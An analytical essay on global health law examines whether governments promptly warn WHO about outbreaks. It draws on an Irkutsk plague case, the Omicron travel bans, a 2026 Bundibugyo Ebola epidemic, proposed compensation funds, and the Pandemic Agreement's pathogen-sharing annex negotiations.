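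The late reply is easier to judge, because Russia had 24 hours to respond once WHO asked, whether or not the death was notifiable. Cullinan reports that it took more than three days, and quotes Silvio Ciobanu, a WHO expert on the Regulations, who called them "very explicit" about the 24 hours but allowed that a state may need a little longer to collect additional details. Rospotrebnadzor maintains that it gave WHO complete information on time, according to *Роспотребнадзор направил в ВОЗ полную информацию о ситуации в Иркутской области* (2026) in Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper. If Russia sent an earlier acknowledgement, that would meet part of the obligation. China's reply in January 2020 missed the same deadline by about a day.

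No treaty requires states to report laboratory-acquired infections as a class, and nobody keeps a global register of high-containment laboratories. Article 7 does cover laboratory accidents that may become an international emergency, and a broken test tube would be relevant information. Twigg therefore goes slightly too far in arguing, in Think Global Health, that no international instrument would oblige Russia to admit it if a pathogen had escaped containment in Irkutsk. But accidents that infect one person and stop there may never reach Article 7's threshold, even though other laboratories could learn from them.

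### What WHO can do with half an answer

WHO can ask again, and it did. It also offered Russia technical help with plague and laboratory safety. Its briefing of 7 October was essentially a list of what it didn't know, which was the most useful thing it could share with other states. The notice three days later served a similar purpose. Because the story was already public, WHO could publish an authoritative account, including that nobody had confirmed a diagnosis.

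WHO has no power to send inspectors to the institute, take a sample or fine anyone. The Director-General could not plausibly have declared an emergency over one death with no sign of spread. After the Wuhan outbreak, the Independent Panel recommended that WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without the government's prior approval, and to visit the sites at short notice with access to samples. Governments did not include those inspection powers in the 2024 amendments. Access to samples would also have linked warnings to the handover of material again, this time so that WHO could check the warning.

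Two problems unrelated to benefits made an incomplete answer from Russia more likely. Rospotrebnadzor is Russia's Focal Point, and Think Global Health points out that it also owns the network of plague institutes to which the Irkutsk laboratory belongs. WHO was therefore asking the laboratory's owner whether the laboratory had made a mistake. Twigg adds that Russia had a political motive, since it has spent years accusing Ukraine of running secret biological weapons laboratories and would not want to admit to an escape from one of its own laboratories.

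Russia has answered such questions properly before. In spring 2025, after reports of patients in Moscow coughing up blood, WHO requested data and learned that laboratories had traced five cases to mycoplasma, a common cause of pneumonia. China Daily (2025) quotes a WHO official who praised Russia's surveillance for this. China also responded within a day in November 2023, when WHO publicly asked about pneumonia in children. Fortune (2023) compared the language of that request to the notice of 5 January 2020. The causes were known infections. Governments may answer fully when the answer is harmless, which would make the procedure least reliable for the most dangerous outbreaks, but four episodes are too few to establish that.

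### Outside sources and their limits

In both Wuhan and Irkutsk, people outside the official channel prompted WHO's inquiry. Someone leaked the Wuhan notices, and a reporting service and WHO's monitoring software picked them up. Taiwan's health authorities also wrote to WHO about them on 31 December. WHO sent China a formal question within a day, and China sent its first official message to WHO two days after that. In the Irkutsk case, WHO sent its letter one day after the press reports and received an answer three days later. Neither government had written to WHO by the time WHO asked, and it is impossible to know whether either would have done so unprompted.

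The controls that delay official reports can also suppress these sources. On 1 January 2020 the Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours about the pneumonia. The reports from Irkutsk were deleted, but others had already copied them.

Outside sources also get things wrong. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026) stated an unconfirmed cause of death as fact. Patnaik (2026), in *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia*, reported two deaths, whereas WHO's notice records one. Such errors are tolerable when a report only needs to prompt WHO to question the government, but they become a problem when the government's answer has so little detail that the press report remains the fullest account available.

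Both cases are well known because the information was slow or incomplete, so they cannot show how often governments behave this way, or whether those that do claim benefits behave worse. They do show that governments can answer late or evasively even when their duty to report has no conditions attached. Separating warnings from bargains over samples would have changed nothing in either place. A supply of outside information did help, as did a WHO with enough staff to follow it up, but both have shrunk. Think Global Health reports that WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by a fifth as it prepared to lose American funding. Paul Keim, an American plague researcher who counts the Irkutsk institute's director as a friend, says that scientific ties between the United States and Russia collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine.

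## Prompt warnings and what followed

In November 2021 scientists in Botswana published the genome of a new coronavirus variant within a week of sequencing it, and South Africa told WHO about the variant the next day. Neither government is known to have set terms first. Four days later, dozens of governments had restricted travel, and many of the restrictions applied to travel from southern Africa. The Ebola epidemic of 2026 was discovered more slowly, but the laboratories that identified the virus also published its genome within days. Both cases are relevant to an October 2026 proposal to pay countries whose outbreaks become international emergencies.

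### Omicron and the travel bans

Botswana's laboratory sequenced four samples on 17 and 18 November as part of its weekly surveillance and found an unusual set of mutations. The patients were visitors on a diplomatic mission. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the health ministry heard about the sequences on 22 November and that they were in GISAID's public database on 23 November.

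In South Africa, laboratories noticed that a standard test had begun to miss one of the virus's genes. On 19 November, sequencing of eight samples with this result revealed a new lineage, which laboratories then found in 29 of 32 routine samples from around Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg. South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November (WHO, 2021). Two days later WHO classed it as a variant of concern and named it Omicron.

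The official warning came five days after South Africa's first result and a day after the genome became public. In Wuhan, a state laboratory had held a complete genome for at least nine days before anyone published one. Silence would not have protected southern Africa for long, because Hong Kong found the variant in a traveller from South Africa at almost the same time.

WHO (2021) counted 56 countries with travel measures in place by 28 November. The count covers more than bans. ICAO (2021), the UN's aviation agency, listed extra testing and compulsory quarantine among the measures, along with cancelled flights and refusals of entry. Mauritius then closed its border to South Africa on 29 November, and India announced new restrictions on 1 December, according to the medical article *Omicron*.

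The measures came too late to keep the variant out. Viana and colleagues estimate that the main Omicron lineage had been spreading since about 9 October, and Belgium confirmed Europe's first case on 26 November. By 16 December, 87 countries had found it. WHO accepted that a mix of risk-based measures might delay the variant's arrival, but advised that blanket bans would not stop it and would discourage countries from reporting and from sharing sequences. Tedros told member states that other countries were penalising Botswana and South Africa for doing the right thing, the Selangor Journal reported. The bans were also costing airlines money, and their trade association, IATA (2021), quoted WHO's advice and called for the bans to end immediately.

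Robert Agyarko and nine co-authors write in Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* that the bans decimated travel and tourism revenue in the region. That statement doesn't estimate the loss. Some visitors would have stayed away even without the bans, because South Africa had more than 22,000 new cases a day by 9 December, so an estimate of what the bans cost can't count every cancelled booking. An estimate of what the *report* cost also has to allow for the bans that would have followed Hong Kong's discovery anyway.

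### What Article 43 allowed

Article 43 of the IHR lets a state adopt health measures that go beyond WHO's recommendations. The measures must protect health at least as well as the recommendations would, and there must be no reasonably available alternative that would give the appropriate protection with less disruption to travel. The state must base its decision on scientific principles and the available evidence of risk. Where that evidence is insufficient, it may use whatever information exists, including WHO's.

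In the last week of November 2021, that allowance for missing evidence favoured the governments that closed their borders. Omicron had more than 30 mutations in its spike protein, the part of the virus that most vaccines target, and it was too early to know how ill it made people, so a health minister could honestly say that the evidence was insufficient. South Africa could have answered that tests and quarantine would protect other countries just as well. But the article does not define how much protection is "appropriate", so each government could set a standard that only a ban would meet.

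The procedure offered little help either. A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must inform WHO of the measure and its public health reasons within 48 hours of imposing it. WHO can then ask the state to reconsider, and an affected country may request consultations. If those fail, the remaining options are negotiation and voluntary arbitration under Article 56, which nobody could have completed in the few weeks when these bans mattered.

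The time limits are also unequal. A state has 24 hours from its assessment to notify WHO of an outbreak, while a state that responds with a ban has three months to review the ban. Some of the 56 governments may well have broken Article 43, particularly those that kept their bans after the variant was spreading at home. But showing this would have required a separate argument about each country's measures and evidence, and even a successful case would have brought no compensation.

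### Bundibugyo virus, 2026

Bundibugyo virus is a species of Ebola known from only two earlier outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2012. Between 30 and 50 percent of the patients died. There is no licensed vaccine or treatment for it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The first known suspected patient, a health worker in Ituri province, falls ill |
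| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu |
| 11 May | A hospital in Uganda admits a man who has travelled from the DRC |
| 13 May | A rapid response team investigates in Ituri |
| 14 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa tests 13 samples |
| 15 May | Laboratories in both countries confirm the virus, and both governments announce it |
| 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency |
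| 18 May | The first complete genomes appear online |

Most of the delay came before anyone knew what the disease was. Eleven days passed between the first known patient's symptoms and the alert, and another ten before laboratories identified the virus. WHO (2026) called this a "four-week detection gap", although the dates in the same notice give three weeks. The outbreak may have started earlier. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) describes clusters of illness resembling haemorrhagic fever that BEACON, an open surveillance programme, had logged in the DRC and neighbouring countries in March and April. Their cause is unresolved, so they may be unrelated to this virus.

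False reassurance from the provincial laboratory in Bunia contributed. The laboratory ran 20 samples through its standard Ebola test, and all came back negative. The test runs on a machine called GeneXpert, which cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, according to WHO's emergency recommendations of 22 May. Promises of vaccines or money would not have changed that. The samples had to go to Kinshasa, on the other side of the country, and armed conflict in the province hinders their transport. Malaria and other fevers with similar early symptoms also made doctors less likely to suspect Ebola.

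It is less clear when the two governments notified WHO. The agency called the message of 5 May an alert and did not name the sender. On 16 May it wrote that it was "following up" with the Focal Points of both countries on "the official IHR notification", which could mean that it was still waiting for the documents or had them and was asking for more. If the Congolese government sent the alert, it warned WHO ten days before the diagnosis, but if somebody else did, the government may have been late. Four health workers had died of an unknown illness within four days, which is serious and unusual under Annex 2, so officials had grounds to notify WHO without a laboratory result.

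Even if there was such a lapse, WHO knew of the illness from 5 May and published both countries' laboratory findings within a day of their announcements. The patient in Uganda entered a private hospital six days after the alert, but WHO did not issue a public notice that hospitals abroad could see until five days later. WHO may have warned governments in confidence before then, but a private hospital does not see those messages.

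On 18 May, three days after the identification, *Initial genomes from May 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (arambaut, 2026) presented the first complete sequences on an open virology forum. The national laboratories of the DRC and Uganda had produced them. In September the Kinshasa laboratory was still sequencing new samples and sharing the results, according to *BDBV outbreak resources* (2026) from Nextstrain, a project that tracks how pathogens evolve. A government that wanted to bargain would have had a strong bargaining position, because developers had no approved product for this virus and needed to know what was circulating.

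The first Congolese samples can be traced as far as Kinshasa, and Uganda tested its own. WHO's notice of 16 May mentions no shipment to a foreign laboratory. Neither the notice nor WHO's recommendations mention a transfer under a specimen-sharing agreement, the kind that commits a country to send samples to the United States. This is only weak evidence that no such transfer took place, because WHO would have no particular reason to announce a bilateral shipment.

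Foreign laboratories may also have been able to obtain the virus from infected patients treated in their own countries. The Netherlands took in an infected health worker from the DRC around the beginning of October, and *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists, mentions an imported case in France.

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) treats the warning and the research separately in its recommendations. The two affected countries were to report suspected and confirmed cases every day. WHO also asked them to work with research partners "when feasible" and to arrange data sharing and equitable access, but the daily reports did not depend on those arrangements.

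The epidemic spread despite the quick announcement and the open genomes. According to WHO, the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths in eight provinces by 2 December. Amid worsening violence, health workers were following up about 80 percent of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95 percent. Uganda had far fewer infections with the same virus and no war in the affected area, and its outbreak ended on 27 August after 20 cases and two deaths.

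### Whether the fear of bans delays reports

WHO's statement that bans discourage reporting is a prediction about the next outbreak. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop came closest to testing it in *Concealing Disease*, which examined trade and travel barriers as a reason for late reports. Worsnop found that countries were unwilling to report, which supports the prediction, but their motive is still inferred. A country that depends on tourism has more to lose from a ban, but it may also have better airports and laboratories, which would speed up its reports.

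Ge's finding that isolated states reported more after the 2005 reform also fits the prediction, but it doesn't show how much of the harm to states that report comes from travel bans.

Laboratories in southern Africa kept sharing Omicron genomes after the travel bans began. Viana and colleagues found 248 from the region in GISAID on 7 December 2021, and by 11 December they were analysing 553 from the main lineage alone. This is evidence that the bans did not immediately discourage the sharing of sequence data. But the variant was already public, and scientists upload the genomes, rather than the ministers who worry about lost tourism. A better test would be how fast the same governments report the next unfamiliar disease, compared with neighbours that the bans spared.

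The DRC has continued to declare Ebola outbreaks. The 2026 epidemic is its seventeenth, and it had declared the sixteenth only eight months earlier. This may be because Ebola is hard to hide and because the country has learned to expect help that outweighs any bans.

### Paying countries that report

Agyarko and his co-authors want to change that calculation by paying affected countries once WHO declares an international emergency or a pandemic emergency. Governments, development banks and regional organisations would set up a fund or an insurance scheme to make the payments. These would be *parametric*, meaning that the amount is fixed in advance and nobody has to assess the damage first. Poorer countries would get more, and rich ones nothing. Agyarko and his co-authors compare this with compensation for farmers whose livestock catch a disease, and they expect the money to arrive within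 days. The DRC and Uganda would have qualified in May.

The fund probably would not have paid South Africa and Botswana, even though the Omicron episode is used to justify it. WHO had declared COVID-19 an emergency in January 2020 and did not declare a new one for Omicron, so the fund would not have been triggered. Nor would it be triggered by any other event that brings bans but never becomes an emergency.

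The trigger could even reward silence. Take Ge's condition that reporting pays when help, *m*, is larger than the bans, *b*, and add a payment *s*. Let *p* be the chance of a declared emergency if the state reports at once, and *q* the chance if it first keeps quiet and the outbreak comes out later. Reporting then pays when

*m* + (*p* − *q*)*s* > *b*.

Suppose that help is worth 0.3, bans cost 0.4 and the payment is 0.5. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, the left side is 0.5 and the state should report. But an early report also makes it easier to stop an outbreak before it becomes an emergency, so *p* could be lower than *q*. If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.4, the left side falls to 0.15, half its value without any payment. This calculation omits the bans that would follow a late discovery, so it makes silence look more attractive than it is. The fund could remove the perverse incentive by paying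 only states that had notified on time. In the second case, this would raise the left side to 0.35, which is still less than the 0.4 cost of bans.

An earlier scheme, the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, had a worse version of this problem. The bank launched it in 2016, after the West African Ebola crisis, to get money quickly to the world's poorest countries. It included up to US$425 million of insurance, which the bank arranged by selling bonds to investors and swaps to insurers. If an outbreak was large enough, the investors lost money and the countries received it.

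The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout. There had to be at least 250 cases, 250 deaths in developing countries and more than one country with 20 deaths or more. More than a fifth of the cases needed laboratory confirmation, and cases in developing countries had to be growing exponentially. At least 12 weeks also had to pass from the start of the outbreak, so reporting on the first day instead of in the second month did not shorten a government's wait.

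COVID-19 met the conditions in April 2020. On 27 April, 88 days after WHO had declared an emergency, the facility allocated US$195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about US$3 million each. It took until 30 September to transfer all of it. The insurance did pay out before the worst of the pandemic in many of the eligible countries, which at that point had less than 1 percent of the world's reported cases. *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*, by the bank's Independent Evaluation Group, nevertheless called the funding "small and not rapid".

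The facility also had a cash fund, which a steering body could release without those conditions. The fund paid US$61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the DRC in 2018 and 2019, and the money moved within days of approval. It went to WHO and UNICEF for the response, at the government's request, so it did not directly help traders who had lost customers. The insurance paid nothing for either outbreak. If the coronavirus rule of 20 deaths in a second country had applied to Ebola, the insurance would not have paid for the 2026 epidemic either, because Uganda had two deaths.

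| Scheme | What releases the money | Who receives it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing Facility, insurance | Size, spread and growth of the outbreak, after a wait | Poorest countries with reported cases | US$195.84 million for COVID-19 |
| Financing Facility, cash | A steering body's approval | WHO and UNICEF, for the response | US$61.4 million for Ebola |
| Pandemic Fund, emergency grants | Its board's decision | The Ebola response in Central and Eastern Africa | Up to US$220.6 million approved in 2026 |
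| Proposal of October 2026 | WHO's declaration | Affected countries, except rich ones | None yet |

The bank did not renew the insurance, and the facility closed in April 2021. African Risk Capacity, an insurer for African governments, began selling Senegal a parametric epidemic policy in 2022. *Scalable solutions in pandemic and epidemic risk finance* (PreventionWeb), written by a member of the team that designed the policy, describes it as still small. The Pandemic Fund, which normally finances preparedness, announced its Ebola grants about two weeks after WHO's declaration, according to allAfrica (2026). Countries can therefore already expect some money after a declaration, but it pays for the response and does not replace lost trade.

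### Compensation, prices and the duty to warn

The October proposal would keep the duty to warn legally separate from any bargain. A state would have to notify WHO even if the fund were empty, and it could not lawfully withhold its warning while it negotiated a larger sum, so the payment would not be a price for the warning. Indonesia, by contrast, could refuse to send its flu samples because others had to ask for them. The proposed trigger also does not mention samples or genomes.

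Donors could undo this by having the fund pay only countries that had shipped samples. A dispute over a permit would then hold up the compensation, and officials might expect that delay when deciding whether to report. A rule that the state must have notified on time would not tie compensation to samples, but somebody would have to decide what "on time" means, because the 24 hours start only after the state's own assessment.

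Even without such conditions, the money could change what governments report and how they describe it. A ministry whose outbreak was close to the threshold would have a reason to emphasise the risk of international spread. One that expected its outbreak to stay small would gain nothing from the fund and would still face the bans. Paying when other countries impose travel bans would match the payment more closely to the loss. Governments already have to tell WHO about such measures within 48 hours, and 56 countries had imposed them within four days of South Africa's report. But that trigger would depend on the banning states reporting their own bans, and they have little reason to do so quickly.

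The proposal would also make payments depend on the Director-General's decision. In May 2026 Tedros consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda, then became the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the expert committee (WHO 2026, remarks of 20 May). Had the fund existed, both ministers would have had a financial interest in his decision, and the donors would have had the opposite interest. The Financing Facility avoided this by hiring an outside firm to calculate whether an outbreak met its conditions, but it had to wait for the firm's figures.

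## The pathogen-sharing annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement

The compensation fund proposed in October 2026 would pay a country whether or not it had shipped any samples. By contrast, WHO's members are negotiating an exchange under the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. States would share dangerous pathogens, and companies would share vaccines and money in return. In September 2026 negotiators came close to agreeing on what a country should do after it detects such a pathogen, including notifying WHO. Until then the bargain had mostly concerned samples and sequence data.

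### What Article 12 promises

Article 12 of the Agreement sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. The article reaffirms states' sovereign rights over their biological resources and places the rapid sharing of material and sequence data "on an equal footing" with the fair sharing of benefits. An annex is supposed to supply the details, and WHO's members are negotiating its text in the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG). The *Draft Annex* (2026) from the IGWG Bureau, the officers who run the group, is dated 9 March and shows how the exchange might work.

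A manufacturer would join the system by signing a contract with WHO. During a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alarm in the IHR, it would aim to make available to WHO 20 percent of the vaccines, drugs and tests it was producing against the pathogen. It would donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the target for WHO at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to set aside 10 million and would have to donate at least 5 million. The other 5 million are less certain, because the draft allows for each manufacturer's "nature and capacity".

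For international emergencies that fall short of a pandemic, Article 12 calls only for "options regarding access" to products. *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), an overview of the talks in June and early July, records support for some minimum share of production in these emergencies but little support for a single fixed percentage. Manufacturers would also pay annual contributions and choose at least two further commitments from a list that includes training, research cooperation and licences for producers in developing countries. Nobody in the system could claim intellectual property over a pathogen or sequence in the form they received it. This rule addresses Saudi Arabia's complaint about the patent application on MERS.

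The doses would go to WHO, and under the draft, a country that shares a virus within days would have no better claim to them than a neighbour that shares nothing. Developing countries as a group might get more vaccines, but each government would still have only a weak reason of its own to share quickly.

### From the missed deadline to May 2027

States cannot sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, an arrangement that *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls uncommon in international law. At least sixty countries must then ratify it before it enters into force, according to *Negotiating Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS)*. Either side in the dispute over samples can therefore hold up the whole treaty, including the parts nobody disputes.

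Governments had planned to finish the annex by May 2026. Talk Africa reported that Africa's 47-member regional bloc had rejected the March draft, arguing that the Bureau had not consulted enough before issuing it. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) of Third World Network, which supports the developing countries' demands, objected in *Bureau PABS Text Only Accommodates EU’s Unreasonable Demands, Promoting Biopiracy* that the draft closely matched the positions of the European Union and other rich countries.

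On 22 May the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. It also widened their mandate to include developing the legally binding contracts that companies would sign with WHO, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), part of the *Geneva Telegram* series from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. More than 80 countries had submitted their own draft contracts in December 2025. The Assembly could hold a special session at the end of 2026 if governments agreed early, but people close to the talks thought this unlikely.

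Three formal rounds have followed. In July the Africa Group and the European Union presented competing designs for the system. In September negotiators worked on which pathogens it would cover and what a country should do when it finds one. The third round ended on 13 November, and its Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The governments still had no final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as their target date.

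### The notification step

The fullest public account of the September talks comes from Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report for Third World Network. It describes convergence on four steps that a country would take after detecting a pathogen:

1. Assess the risk and identify the pathogen.
2. Notify WHO.
3. Make material and sequence data available through authorised or designated bodies.
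4. Attach a persistent identifier to the material and the data, so that others can trace where they came from.

Under the March draft, a country would have sent material to a laboratory in WHO's network and then told WHO that it had done so, which is closer to a delivery notice than a warning. But the same article required the country to provide "accurate and sufficiently detailed public health information", a phrase that closely follows Article 6 of the IHR, so the duties to report and to share already overlapped. The September version makes notification a separate step, before anyone hands over material.

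This order is right for public health, but it also makes the warning one of the things that countries may agree to do only if they get something in return. Ramakrishnan writes that governments have not agreed to make the steps a legal obligation, and that whether they do will depend on the access conditions and benefits the system finally offers. A developing-country delegate told Third World Network that governments like theirs could not accept obligations to share material and sequence data while rich countries refused contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

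The delegate's condition applied to material and sequence data, and the delegate did not threaten to withhold a warning until companies promised vaccines. But if governments accept or reject the four steps as a package, the duty to notify will depend on a negotiation about samples, even if no one intended that.

Ramakrishnan's account relies on what delegates said in conversation. Few outsiders could check it because the organisers kept the press out of the talks entirely, as Patnaik (2026) complained in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*. Convergence among delegates is also much less definite than an agreed text.

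Much of the disagreement about notification is about timing. Many countries, mainly developed ones, want a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, then share material and data on request. According to Ramakrishnan's sources, the European Union worries that a government could identify such a pathogen and not report it because nobody was at immediate risk.

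Many other countries reject this rule. They point out that scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote animal reservoirs, where the viruses pose no immediate risk of infecting people. They want the country to assess the risk first and notify WHO only on the basis of that assessment.

The European worry is serious, because early notice of a dangerous bat virus would let laboratories prepare tests before the first patient fell ill. But wildlife surveys can turn up many viruses that never infect anybody, and a day is rarely enough to tell which ones matter. A strict rule might even reduce the number of discoveries. If sequencing a bat virus obliges a ministry to notify WHO and hand over samples, the ministry can avoid both duties by not paying for the survey. WHO's review committee had a similar fear about compulsory consultation under the IHR.

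### One bat virus under two treaties

Suppose scientists in the invented country catch bats in a remote cave on 1 June. By 10 June they have sequenced a new coronavirus, and on 20 June an experiment shows that it can enter human cells. Nobody in the nearby villages is ill.

Under the IHR, officials would assess the discovery using the four questions in Annex 2. A new coronavirus is unusual, so the answer to one question is yes. With no patients, they could reasonably judge that the public health impact is not serious. They have no evidence that the virus is about to cross a border, and no foreign government has a reason to restrict trade or travel. One yes is not enough, so Article 6 does not require a notification. Article 8 says only that the state *should* keep WHO advised of such events.

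The annex could require a warning in this case, depending on which proposal prevails. Under the 24-hour rule, the country would have to notify WHO by 11 June if the sequence alone identifies the virus as having pandemic potential, or by 21 June if officials also need the experiment. The proposed definition covers listed pathogens and novel ones that meet certain criteria. During the September round, negotiators informally discussed how to draw up the list and what the criteria should be, but they had not yet taken up the draft provisions on either. If the criteria stay vague, a country could largely decide for itself when the 24 hours began, as it can under Article 6. If the country may instead assess the risk first, it might notify WHO in August or conclude that it need not.

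Now suppose a man who collects bat droppings for fertiliser enters hospital on 5 July with severe pneumonia and tests positive for the virus. His illness is serious and unusual, so officials answer yes to two of the assessment questions. If they complete their assessment on 7 July, the IHR require them to notify WHO by 8 July.

| Situation | IHR, Article 6 | Annex with the 24-hour rule | Annex with risk assessment first |
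|---|---|---|---|
| Virus in bats, no human cases | No duty to notify | 11 or 21 June | After the assessment, if it finds enough risk |
| First patient | 8 July | Notification already due | After the assessment, but no effect on the IHR deadline |
| Does the duty depend on benefits? | No | Undecided | Undecided |

For a pathogen found only in the bats, neither treaty requires a warning today, because the annex is not in force. If developing countries accept the 24-hour rule only in exchange for vaccines, the bargain will have produced a new warning rather than made an existing one conditional. The danger is in the second row, where the same step in the annex would also cover human outbreaks that states must already report without getting anything in return.

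### Would the IHR duty survive intact?

The March draft has no clause stating that the annex leaves duties under the IHR unaffected. It directs states to comply with "applicable international law", which presumably includes the IHR. It mentions the IHR by name only twice, both times in a list of benefits that companies may offer.

The omission would not repeal Article 6. A state can obey both treaties by notifying WHO on whichever date comes first, and Article 57 of the IHR supports reading the two treaties as compatible. A government that cited the annex to justify hiding human cases would have a weak legal argument.

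A reluctant ministry could still use the annex as an excuse for delay. Because the annex would be newer than the IHR and more specific about pandemic pathogens, the ministry could tell WHO that it was still completing the national risk assessment the annex calls for. By the time lawyers had settled whether the excuse was valid, the warning would have lost most of its value.

The March draft also makes the problem worse by requiring all elements of the system to start at the same time. This protects developing countries from having to give up their pathogens before any company has signed a contract. But if notification is one of those elements, it would also have to wait until the contracts were signed.

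Negotiators could fix this in a sentence or two. The annex could state that the duty to notify under the IHR applies regardless of any contract, and that a notification under the IHR also counts under the annex. The bat virus would need its own clause, because Article 6 does not cover it. Alternatively, the annex could leave notification out. In the European Union's diagram of its proposal, a country detects and identifies a pathogen and then shares it, with no notification step in between.

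### Who would hold the data

The two designs from July have much in common, despite the arguments about them. Buder writes that both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, existing sequence databases that WHO would recognise, and legally binding contracts. They differ on where material and data should be kept, the conditions under which others may use them, and when a user starts to owe benefits.

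Under the Africa Group's *federated model*, a country keeps its sequence data in a database of its choice, ideally a national one. A vaccine company that wants to study the new coronavirus registers once with a hub at WHO and accepts the terms of use, which include benefit-sharing. The hub sends the company's request to the country's database. According to Cullinan's *Pandemic Talks* (2026), the company must also accept a data access agreement with the country or its regional centre and sign a contract with WHO. That contract commits the company to donate 10 percent of the products it develops and to supply another 10 percent at cost.

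The company then runs its analysis in a secure online environment and keeps only the results. The company could not download the raw sequence without the country's permission (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*). A national laboratory would send the virus itself to a reference laboratory, and every recipient would have to sign a standard transfer agreement.

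The European Union and others have argued that centralised systems could be slow. In response, the African proposal cites a European genomic network that covers 22 countries and, according to the proposal, responds to queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That figure excludes the time a company's lawyers would need to read a country's extra terms.

A ban on downloads would also be hard to combine with vaccine development. To make an mRNA vaccine, a company needs the exact code of at least one viral gene. If it designs the vaccine in the secure environment, exporting the design also exports part of the sequence. The same is true of a diagnostic test, such as the one CDC designed for H7N9 in 2013 from genomes posted online. The federated model could support this work only if countries permitted such exports routinely and quickly.

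The European Union's *hybrid model* lets the providing country choose how much to ask for. *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), the slides that Spain presented in July, shows three routes marked like traffic lights:

- **Green:** the user accepts a binding agreement on matters such as biosafety, with no benefit-sharing conditions.
- **Orange:** the user also commits to signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO later.
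- **Red:** the user gets nothing until it has signed that contract.

Laboratories in WHO's network would hold and pass on the pathogen samples. Sequence data would go into databases that WHO recognises, including some that do not require users to identify themselves. A country could also share pathogens outside the system, under its own access law or a bilateral deal.

| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
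|---|---|---|
| Who holds the sequence data | The country or a regional centre | Databases that WHO recognises |
| When a user accepts benefit-sharing | Before access | Before access, later or not at all, as the country chooses |
| When products fall due | Under the contract, once the manufacturer has products | In an international or pandemic emergency, from manufacturers with a contract |
| Sharing outside the system | The Africa Group objects to parallel channels | Allowed |

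The hybrid model is weakest on benefits. According to the slides, all users would have legally binding obligations at all times, but on the green route these cover only the terms of use, and a company has only an "incentive" to sign a contract. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan note that the orange route sets no deadline for signing and no consequence for a company that never signs. By contrast, the European Union's regulation on the Nagoya Protocol gives users of emergency pathogens a fixed period to conclude their contracts. Developing countries also oppose anonymous databases, because WHO would have to track down users before it could ask them for anything.

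Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention, whom Cullinan quotes, thinks a hybrid best reflects how scientists already work. During recent outbreaks they shared sequences through both open and restricted platforms. Finch would still add enforceable benefit-sharing obligations and persistent identifiers, which would remove part of the objection.

Under the hybrid model, the providing country would mostly decide how quickly to share. If it chose green, it could release the coronavirus genome the same afternoon. If it chose red, it could withhold the virus until a company had signed, much as some permit laws allow now. The federated model would require every user to sign first, so the delay would depend on whether companies had signed before the outbreak. Under either model, a country could warn WHO before settling the terms for sharing.

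### What withholding a pathogen can achieve

Developing countries base their case for linking pathogen access to benefits on the experience of COVID-19. In July, Barbados told the negotiators on behalf of the Caribbean Community that small island states had waited at the end of the queue for vaccines, even though countries had shared the virus and its sequences promptly. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan report that Barbados blamed these states' low purchasing power and said voluntary measures would not help them. Talk Africa, citing *BMJ Global Health*, reports that Africa has 17 percent of the world's population but received less than 3 percent of COVID-19 vaccines.

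Many governments concluded from this experience that they should secure their share before handing anything over. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement on Hold* (2026) reports that roughly 100 low- and middle-income countries make guaranteed access to medical products a condition of rapid sharing. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, argues that the March draft is unfair because it would bind states to share pathogens while leaving companies free to decide whether to join.

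James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, shares the aim of guaranteed vaccines but thinks this is a poor way to get them. In a briefing for negotiators, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), he argues that withholding a pathogen gives a country little leverage if a company can get it elsewhere. The COVID-19 virus spread so widely that samples were easy to obtain. Many countries have also signed agreements to share pathogens outside the system. A company with another source has little reason to sign a contract that could require it to set aside up to a fifth of its output.

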